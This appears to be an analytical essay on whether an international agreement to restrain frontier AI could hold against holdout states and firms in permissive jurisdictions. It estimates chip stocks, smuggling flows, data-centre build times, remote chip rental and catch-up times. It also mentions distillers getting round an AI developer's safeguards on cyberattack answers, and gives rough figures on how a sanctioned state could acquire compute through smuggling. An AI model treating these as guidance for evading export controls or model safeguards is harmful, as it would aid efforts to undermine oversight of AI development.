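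Some of that evidence supports Anthropic. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The test results of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, also suggest distillation. It came close to the leading models on general benchmarks but scored only 32% on a test of writing software exploits, where the leading American models averaged 76%. One explanation, given in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, is that Anthropic's safeguards block answers about advanced cyberattacks, so anyone distilling Claude would have collected few of them.

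Later models weaken that explanation. By September, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Zhipu could hardly have distilled Mythos Preview at scale, because Anthropic had given it only to selected partners. By November, Moonshot's next model had matched a leading closed model from June. Unless both companies found ways around the safeguards of other American models, they developed these skills largely without copying the blocked answers.

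People who train models also tend to think the dependence is exaggerated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by someone at the AI company Zyphra, which itself distils, argues that copied answers mainly give a model a good start before reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts. The large gains come during that later stage, where the hard part is building good training environments. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without any copied reasoning, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay experts in China to write the examples, as American companies pay experts now.

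Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open models are now good enough to teach. He also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to affect Moonshot's Kimi K3 much, although White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, and would most hurt independent companies that don't have large businesses to supply their own data.

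A rough calculation also suggests that losing access to distillation would set followers back only temporarily. Suppose distillation cuts a follower's compute needs by a factor of three to five. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, the follower would recover in 7 to 11 months. But much of that yearly gain may come from the leaders. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, although DeepSeek has also contributed important methods. A pause by the leaders would probably slow followers more by ending this supply of ideas than by ending distillation.

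The evidence suggests that Chinese companies depend partly on American discoveries. If the United States paused alone, they would probably catch up within months and then progress more slowly, since they would have to make the discoveries themselves. A three-month lag shows only how fast they can follow existing work, so it is a poor guide to how fast they would advance on their own.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

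Kimi K3 also set off a political argument. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, responded by signing a letter asking the government to leave open weights unrestricted, and Google and OpenAI signed later. Anthropic declined to sign, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

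Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He agreed that open models widen access and competition, but rejected the letter's claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects it to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and treatments take years. For cyberattacks there are examples on both sides. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to fight off an attack by OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

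Amodei argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This argument applies directly to outsiders. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, and says that this would work only if China took part.

### How the signing date sets the floor

Open-weight models have to be tested before release because their developers lose control of them afterwards. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Published weights are files that people can copy, share and run on private machines, so ordering the developer to take them down does not remove the copies. An agreement can stop new releases and limit further training, but the best open model on the day of signing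 remains available to every outsider with the hardware to run it.

How capable a model outsiders can copy depends heavily on when an agreement stops new releases. If releases had stopped at the end of June 2026, the best open model for cyberattacks would have been GLM-5.2, which completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network in tests by UK AISI and CAISI (2026). A month later it would have been Kimi K3, which averaged 17 steps and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. By late November it would have been Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. At that rate, waiting a year to sign would leave outsiders with a model that can handle tasks about eight times as long.

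The effect on how long restraint stays safe can be even larger. Suppose the danger line is D months of progress beyond today's best public models, at the leaders' current pace, and open models lag them by L months. If governments sign after s months, outsiders are still D + L − s months of progress from the line. An outsider who advances at a fraction r of the leaders' pace then reaches it in (D + L − s) / r months. The table uses an L of three months and an invented D of 24 months.

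| Signing date | Progress left to make | Time needed at half the leaders' pace | Time needed at one-eighth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 27 months | 4.5 years | 18 years |
| June 2027 | 21 months | 3.5 years | 14 years |
| December 2027 | 15 months | 2.5 years | 10 years |

By Tadepalli's equation, an outsider with as much research labour as a leading company but a hundredth of its research compute progresses at one-eighth of the company's pace. Delaying an agreement by one year therefore shortens its protection against that outsider by eight years, because the leaders make progress in that year that would have taken the outsider eight. If progress speeds up during the negotiations, the loss is greater.

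These figures assume that releases stop on the day of signing and that nobody rushes to publish beforehand. The first assumption is reasonable if both founders sign, because American and Chinese companies built all the leading open models in Raschka's comparison. The second is doubtful, because a company that expects a ban might publish its best model while it still can, and a single such release could reduce the lag to zero. To prevent that, the two governments would have to restrict releases when talks begin.

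## Estimating holdout states

How long the agreement protects its members depends largely on how fast an outsider can get from the best open model to the danger line. An assessor can estimate a holdout state's speed from five inputs: the AI chips already in the country, the chips it could still obtain, the power and buildings to run them, the people who know how to train frontier models, and the government's will to try.

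### Turning the five inputs into a date

Tadepalli's equation uses research labour and research compute to estimate a state's pace of progress as a fraction of a leading company's. This requires an estimate of the company's research chips. At $3 per chip-hour, Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 would rent about 1.5 million H100-equivalents around the clock. If two-thirds of them are used for research, a leading company has roughly a million research chips. A state with 100,000 chips and a third as many capable researchers would then progress at 0.1^0.45 × 0.33^0.55, or about a fifth of the company's pace.

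Researchers are harder to count than chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to frontier research. Training more takes years, so a government that needed them sooner would hire foreigners or call its nationals home from foreign companies. In a post about states that stay outside its treaty, the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that even a few researchers who relocate could make a disproportionate difference to a holdout's programme.

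Building data centers and supplying them with power adds a delay if the country has nowhere to run its chips. Political will determines when the work starts. It also determines how many of the country's chips are used for it, because a government can requisition chips that companies are using for something else.

time to the danger line = time to decide and build + progress needed / pace

The final training run needs a separate check. A state could make all the necessary discoveries and still lack the chips for the run.

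### Chips by country

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's shares, that would be about 12 million in the United States, 1.7 million in China and 3.1 million everywhere else.

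These numbers go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In a separate report on Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The world total in December 2026 is therefore probably above 40 million. If the shares have held, China has 3 or 4 million, and countries other than China and the United States have about 7 million.

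Good figures for individual middle powers are scarce. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares of the world's large clusters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all of Europe will own about 5% of the world's AI computing power by 2031, and countries outside Europe, China and the United States about 11%. Large projects planned in those other countries total almost 24 gigawatts, compared with the forecast's figure of 21 gigawatts for Europe.

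An assessor estimating a holdout state's computing power should count every chip in the country, whoever owns it, because the government could seize foreign-owned data centres on its territory. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and some of their data centres are abroad.

A state's total chip count can also mislead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the total matters much less than having enough chips in one place for one good project. CSIS forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips of all kinds at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but concluded that China could still match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips.

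### The chip supply chain

A state that runs short of chips can't easily make its own. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could starve holdouts because so few companies can carry out each step of production:

1. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips. They need specialized design software, which CSIS says China would have to develop almost from scratch.
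2. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the leading chips, building up the circuits on discs of silicon.
3. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Older machines have to build up a fine pattern from several coarser exposures, which is slower, costs more and goes wrong more often.
4. The processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate this market.
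5. A packaging plant mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny wires between them.

A coalition of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could refuse to supply any of these, and a holdout would have to replace every one.

China has tried harder than anyone to make its own AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Memory is the main bottleneck. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its manufacturer, SMIC, has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese versions probably won't arrive until after 2030. SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224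 million. Chinese chips also come with worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training with Western chips when they can get them.

However, 4% of Nvidia's output, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, could still perform about 10^28 operations in a year at 35% utilisation. Even 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 230,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a 10^26 run in two weeks. A restraint agreement needs to keep China below a fixed danger line. Control of the supply chain may not do that, even though it keeps China from matching the United States chip for chip. The MIRI team's argument is much stronger for states with no comparable chip industry, which would have only the chips they already hold, whatever they could smuggle, and any computing they could rent abroad.

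The MIRI team also expects a holdout's stock of chips to shrink as they break down and become obsolete. This probably won't limit the holdout much while training methods keep improving. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and methods improved threefold, the surviving chips could still do 2.7 times as much as the full stock could the year before.

### How many chips get past the controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling into China is the best available test of whether a coalition could keep chips from a determined buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

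Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips to China from both ends. At the export end, it added up the chips alleged in indictments and press reports to have left legitimate channels, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling, with a middle assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the total. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

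At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of grey-market dealers by their yearly sales. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 200 and 12,000 chips. After allowing for buyers who bypass the dealers, it reached a median of about 700,000. It then combined the two results, giving more weight to the export side.

Both halves of the estimate are weakly supported. Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but explicitly say only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres, but those chips could be somewhere other than China. The assumed detection rate is based on evidence about tax evasion and corporate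 fraud. Combining the two halves also gave a narrower range than either had alone, even though both probably count some of the same chips.

Trade statistics provide some separate support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone.

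The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published a lower estimate that covered only 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) modelled two routes: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and front companies that pose as cloud providers and buy in bulk. Its median was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000. The estimates differ more on computing power, with CNAS at 103,000 H100-equivalents and Epoch AI at 159,000, because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips were recent models. Most of Epoch AI's cumulative total comes from 2025, when smugglers obtained Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips. The two estimates for 2024 are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took its dealer numbers and sales volumes from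 CNAS.

Small fractions of these totals would be enough to worry about. A government that gathered a tenth of the median in one place would have 66,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, they would perform

66,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is twice the round figure for matching the best models of 2026. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, 66,000 chips cost $3.3 billion. A poorer state could buy 10,000 chips for $500 million and complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 11 months.

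Other holdouts would find smuggling harder than China has. Dealers in China sell openly because Chinese law does not forbid it, and they have rich technology companies as customers. Under an agreement that included China, the Chinese government would enforce the controls, and inspectors at the large clusters would notice missing chips sooner. Enforcement could also be much better. CNAS calculates that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than twice the responsible American agency's yearly budget for enforcing export controls.

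Plan A allows for only 1.5% of the world's chips staying hidden, but Epoch AI's median estimate implies that one country smuggled in twice that share. A coalition that controls the supply chain could probably keep a holdout from getting millions of chips, but tens of thousands might still get through.

### Power and building time

A holdout state that has chips still has to install them in a data centre. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned build for a gigawatt site is twelve months. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

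These are American records, set by rich companies with experienced contractors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track a more typical case in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later, in June 2025. Individual buildings there have taken about two years on average. By August 2026 the site used 170 megawatts and had computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, about 7% as much as the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

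Horinger needs about 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need around 210 megawatts, which most middle powers could supply from their existing grids. Newer Nvidia chips would need less. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 megawatts, which a state could take from an existing factory's supply. CSIS suggests that aluminium smelters could hide even large clusters because they already use a great deal of power.

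An assessor should allow one to two years of construction time for a state that has to build a large site, a few months for one that can convert an existing building, and none for one whose chips are already running. Construction delays protect signatories least against small runs.

### Four kinds of holdout

The table applies the method to rough cases. It assumes the holdout starts from an open model three months behind the best public one, except for the United States, which starts at the frontier. The distances to the danger line, 24 months and 6 months of progress at the leaders' current pace, are invented, and the staffing figures are guesses. The times leave out any delay for deciding and building.

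| Holdout | Research chips (H100-equivalents) | Researchers, compared with a leading company | Pace | Line 24 months away | Line 6 months away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 million or more | Equal | 1 | 2 years | 6 months |
| China | 300,000 to 1 million | Equal | 0.6 to 1 | 2 to 4 years | 9 to 15 months |
| Middle power, still buying chips | 500,000 | One-third | 0.4 | 6 years | 2 years |
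| Middle power, cut off | 100,000 | One-third | 0.2 | 12 years | 4 years |
| Sanctioned state | 10,000 | One-tenth | 0.04 | 63 years | 21 years |
| Chip supplier that keeps its output | 1 million | One-third | 0.55 | 4 years | 16 months |

No coalition could cut the United States off from AI computing power. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could stop new supplies of AI chips, but the American stock of AI chips in late 2025 could already perform 10^28 operations in about a month. An agreement without the United States would therefore accomplish very little.

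China is easier to slow down. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply disruptions. The range in the table depends on how many chips the Chinese government moves from serving customers to a single project. CSIS describes institutions that could move them, including a party commission set up in 2023 to direct science policy and a national network for pooling computing power. If the government refused to restrain AI, it would probably use these institutions.

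For the middle powers, the uncertainty is mostly about whether they have the people and the will. France has Mistral, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) says South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also have serious models. Foreign governments can also misjudge how quickly such countries advance. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap with American ones in cyberattack ability faster than intelligence agencies expected. But a middle power has a lot to lose from sanctions and could get most of what it wants from AI by buying access to other countries' models, so an assessor might reasonably give most of them a low chance of trying at all.

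Sanctioned states such as Russia, Iran and North Korea may be more willing to hold out, since they have less trade left to lose. Reliable public counts of their AI chips are hard to find, so the 10,000 in the table represents what $500 million might buy from smugglers. The calculation gives 63 years for such a state to cross the loss-of-control line through its own research, which in effect means it would not. If open models could do research well enough to make up for the missing staff, the time would fall to 18 years, or 6 years for the nearer line, though the state would still need enough chips to run them. It could get there sooner if others kept publishing better methods. The more immediate worry is that it would misuse an open model it had downloaded.

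A holdout that controls part of the chip supply is also dangerous because it could keep chips for itself. Nvidia's 2026 output averages almost 2 million H100-equivalents a month, so Taiwan could collect a million by keeping about two weeks' worth. However, TSMC's processors are of little use without high-bandwidth memory, much of which comes from South Korea. South Korea is in a stronger position, because Samsung makes advanced processors as well as memory. The Netherlands has ASML but no plant that makes leading AI chips, so it could not build a large cluster from its own products.

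All three could do more harm by selling to other holdouts than by building AI themselves. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, shows how much one seller's decision can matter. If the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. A coalition should therefore recruit these suppliers before turning to middle powers that only buy chips.

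### How much time a pause would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate six months for a lone American pause and a couple of years for a US-China deal without global enforcement. The only source they cite for either estimate is a chart of trends by country from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Other measurements roughly agree with the six-month figure. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. For individual Chinese models, CAISI measured a lag of eight months and Raschka measured three. The gap could reach nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

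These figures are good estimates of how soon the United States would lose its lead if it paused alone, although the leading companies' unreleased models would add some time. China would take longer to cross the danger line, somewhere between nine months and four years on the table's assumptions, and probably more if Chinese companies depend on American discoveries. It would take less time if the United States paused but let chip exports resume.

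The two-year estimate is harder to test, because few companies outside the United States and China build frontier models. In one comparison of benchmark scores, Mistral was less than 5 months behind the frontier in July 2024 but almost 18 months behind in February 2026. The estimate is therefore plausible for a middle power that relies on its own models, but such a country could instead download a Chinese model that is three months behind and build on it. If catching up with today's public frontier were all that mattered, a US-China deal would gain only months.

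A more distant danger line gives the signatories more time. In the table, a middle power that can still buy chips takes about two years to reach a line 6 months beyond today's best models and about six years to reach one 24 months beyond. MIRI's estimate is reasonable if the line is close but too pessimistic if it is far. Cutting off the country's chip supply would roughly double both times.

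## Estimating firms in permissive jurisdictions

Unlike a holdout state, a firm can't raise taxes to pay for an AI project. It needs customers or investors, someone to sell or rent it chips, and skilled staff, and most of these would probably be subject to signatories' laws. Signatories could therefore cut off what the firm needs without acting against its host country. How quickly this works depends on what the host government gains from the firm and which of the firm's needs goes unmet first. Both factors differ between a firm that was always based outside the agreement, one that moves there, and one that stays at home but trains its models on computers abroad.

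### Firms already based in a holdout state

A firm of this kind may be able to rely on local customers, staff and banks. If China stayed out of an agreement, its largest AI companies could probably do without foreign money. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI will double in 2026 to $139 billion, although China's buildout is still only 15 to 20% the size of America's. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and find that a single company leases a fifth of it.

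A firm in a permissive jurisdiction would run short of advanced chips before other inputs, but only gradually, since it would keep the ones it has. Its government gains tax revenue and technology it can use, and would probably rescue the firm if signatories tried to bankrupt it. An assessor therefore doesn't need to estimate the firm separately from the state.

A firm in a small holdout state is more vulnerable to losing customers in signatory states. Its home market can't fund frontier training, so it would depend on sales to those customers and would lose most of its revenue as soon as they stopped buying.

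### Firms that move

A leading developer that moved abroad could bring experienced staff, unpublished methods and the weights of models it has never released. A small country would need years to produce any of these itself, so its government might offer a lot to get them.

A firm that moved to a non-member country would probably have to leave its AI chips behind. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of MIRI's treaty that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires members to give inspectors 14 days' notice before moving AI chips anywhere. That would leave time to stop a shipment to a non-member. The firm would then have to find new chips in a country that signatories no longer supply.

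A firm that moved to a permissive jurisdiction would also need its staff to move. The draft cites a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI research lab, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a very large compute budget. If he is right, governments could track them individually. The draft would let inspectors monitor where such researchers live and work.

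Moving a firm's headquarters abroad doesn't necessarily end its home government's influence. The AI start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, but after Meta agreed to buy it that December, the Chinese government began reviewing whether the deal complied with its technology export rules. Founders and employees also often have relatives, property or former colleagues at home, which the government can use to pressure them.

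A rule that depends on where a company is based gives the company a reason to move. In May 2026 the US government confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries anywhere in the world, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company can't avoid this requirement by opening a foreign branch, but it might by moving its parent company abroad. The best time to move is before an agreement takes effect, while moving is still legal, so an assessor should watch for new headquarters and transfers of senior staff during the negotiations.

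### Firms that rent computers abroad

Chinese companies have rented chips abroad for years. Many train models in Southeast Asia, where they can use advanced American chips, and serve customers from data centres in China, according to 华尔街见闻's August 2026 report *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. Until November 2026 most of these rentals were legal, because American export law covered shipments of chips but not remote access to them. A company broke the law if it rented without permission while under American sanctions, hid its identity behind a shell company, or moved the chips to China.

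Tencent agreed to pay the American company Oracle about $7 billion to lease about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia for five years, according to 虎嗅网's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That is about $1.60 per chip-hour. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, which could complete a 10^26 run in about six weeks. The British company Nscale has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers, and Tencent is to use 6,000 newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

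These deals are part of a regional boom. In the Malaysian state of Johor, data-centre capacity under contract grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 megawatts. Faisal (2026), in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*, reports a New York Times analysis which found that at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had Chinese part-owners or customers. American investors, including state pension administrators, had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with ties to China that build, supply or run data centres in the region.

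A host such as Malaysia gains construction work, rent and electricity sales. It does not need any particular tenant, so it has little reason to accept sanctions to protect one. The tenant depends most on the owner of the chips, who can cut off its access remotely within minutes.

The United States has begun to use that dependence. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Owners who already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand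 and Brazil, and governments that tolerate evasion could face measures such as import restrictions.

The rule is too loose for a restraint agreement. Its threshold for a significant amount equals about 760 H100s under the rating system described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That many chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit for all training, in about six weeks. The threshold counts linked data centres together, but a firm could rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites and try to train across them.

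The threat to owners could also fail. An owner that wants next year's chips will take it seriously, but one that already has all the chips it needs might prefer to keep a paying tenant. New middlemen can also appear quickly. Megaspeed, a cloud company suspected of smuggling, received Nvidia's approval within four days of its founding in 2023 and later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

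The United States was also slow to close the rental gap, doing so four years after it first restricted chip sales to China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to control remote access, which then went to the Senate. On 22 July a White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. By early August the government was tracing such rentals, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026), but the rule came out only in mid-November. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that Chinese companies expected the rule and tried to rent more foreign capacity first. The deadline for existing customers is 90 days after the rule's release, nearly seven months after the accusation.

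The Gulf states are a different kind of host because they want to become AI powers themselves. In May 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, the Emirati company G42 and others announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. At 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the first stage would hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents and the full site about 500,000, or more with newer, more efficient chips. If the United Arab Emirates stayed outside an agreement, American companies would have to withdraw, but the chips would remain. The government could hand them to a local firm, which would be held back first by the loss of the American engineers and later by a lack of new chips.

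American companies can ship chips to their own sites in the five listed countries without a licence if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The November rule was not written to prevent this, which makes sense for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but a restraint agreement would have to include inspections of those sites too.

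### What shipping, tax and cryptocurrency suggest

Companies in other industries have used lax jurisdictions for decades. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage, though most of the owners are based elsewhere. Multinational companies book profits in low-tax countries. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance left China in 2017, moved several times, and then said it had no headquarters.

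Governments have regained some control over businesses that use permissive jurisdictions, at points those businesses couldn't avoid. Since the 1980s, European countries have jointly inspected foreign ships in their ports and detained unsafe ones, whatever flag they fly. A 2021 agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax lets other countries collect the difference when a tax haven charges less. In 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to American charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, largely because it had served American customers without following American law. For AI, the best equivalent point of control is the supply of advanced chips.

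AI firms are harder to move than any of these businesses. An owner can change a ship's registration with some paperwork, and an accountant can move profits without moving anything physical. A frontier developer needs buildings, a lot of electricity and thousands of imported chips, so signatories have more time to notice the move.

The comparison understates the risk in two other ways. Port inspections are worthwhile even if some unsafe ships get through, because every detained ship reduces the harm, but a single firm can cause a restraint agreement to fail. A ship also has to return to port, and an exchange needs customers every day, whereas a developer trying to cross the danger line may need its suppliers only until training ends.

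### Duties that follow people and companies abroad

The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes "do-not-assist" duties that would forbid members, their people and their companies to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or equip banned research anywhere in the world. People and companies would remain bound after leaving, and researchers who moved to a non-member to continue such work would risk arrest. The team would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue employer to hire.

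*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is worded more narrowly. Its ban on assistance applies to governments. Each government must prevent banned research "by any entity within its jurisdiction" and penalise "domestic researchers". Whether that covers an American working in Dubai would depend on how the United States wrote its own law.

International law allows a state to regulate its citizens abroad. In October 2022 the United States required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and soon afterwards a leading Chinese memory-chip maker reportedly asked American employees in important jobs to leave. But a state can't send police into another country without that country's consent. It would have to request extradition, which usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and in a permissive jurisdiction it wouldn't be.

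Signatories have less power over foreign nationals. Suppose an Indian engineer works for an Emirati company and neither country has signed. She is not a citizen or resident of any signatory, though signatories could refuse her a visa or freeze money she keeps in their banks, and might arrest her if she visited. These measures may not worry her much if she has no plans to travel or work in their countries.

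Signatories have more power over hardware. Morrison Foerster explains that the American rule covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. It also applies to American chips inside foreign products. The law firm calls some of the government's claims about earlier rentals contestable, so owners may challenge them.

The do-not-assist duty would therefore be most effective at stopping an American or Chinese company from moving its laboratory abroad, since most of its staff and investors would be subject to signatories' laws. It would do little against a company whose founders, staff and investors all come from non-members, so signatories would have to rely on controlling the chips instead.

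### Undercutting and lobbying

Outside firms can also weaken an agreement without building anything dangerous. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that they could undercut firms with compliance costs, and that those firms would then lobby their governments not to join. Outside firms would lobby too, because they would keep the profits from working close to the point where AI becomes dangerous but would not pay for a catastrophe. The team proposes banning imports of outside firms' AI services, among other measures.

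Price competition is already strong. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, found that leading Chinese developers mostly offered their best models at a steep discount to American ones. Customers therefore have cheaper alternatives to American models, though the finding doesn't show that weaker safety rules are what make Chinese models cheaper.

Under MIRI's limits, quality might matter more than price. An outside firm could eventually sell a better model than any member firm was allowed to make, and the gap would widen every year as the outside firm improved its models. The gap would be smaller under Plan A, at least before its pause, because members' models would keep improving too.

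Companies inside the agreement would have different interests. A restrained developer might lobby to leave the agreement or for tougher action against rivals outside it. Cloud companies could profit from those rivals. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

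Recent American policy suggests that pressure from industry and allied governments works against export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) then paused a rule that extended export restrictions to companies affiliated with blacklisted ones. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group expects future policy to fall somewhere between making deals with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing. An assessor should not assume that a cut-off will last just because a government has announced it.

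### A firm with 50,000 rented chips

Suppose a firm rents 50,000 H100-equivalents in a permissive jurisdiction and uses all of them for research and training. At 35% utilisation, the chips perform about 1.5 × 10^24 operations a day. The firm could exceed MIRI's training limit in 16 hours and finish a 10^26 run in 66 days. A 10^28 run would take 18 years at today's efficiency.

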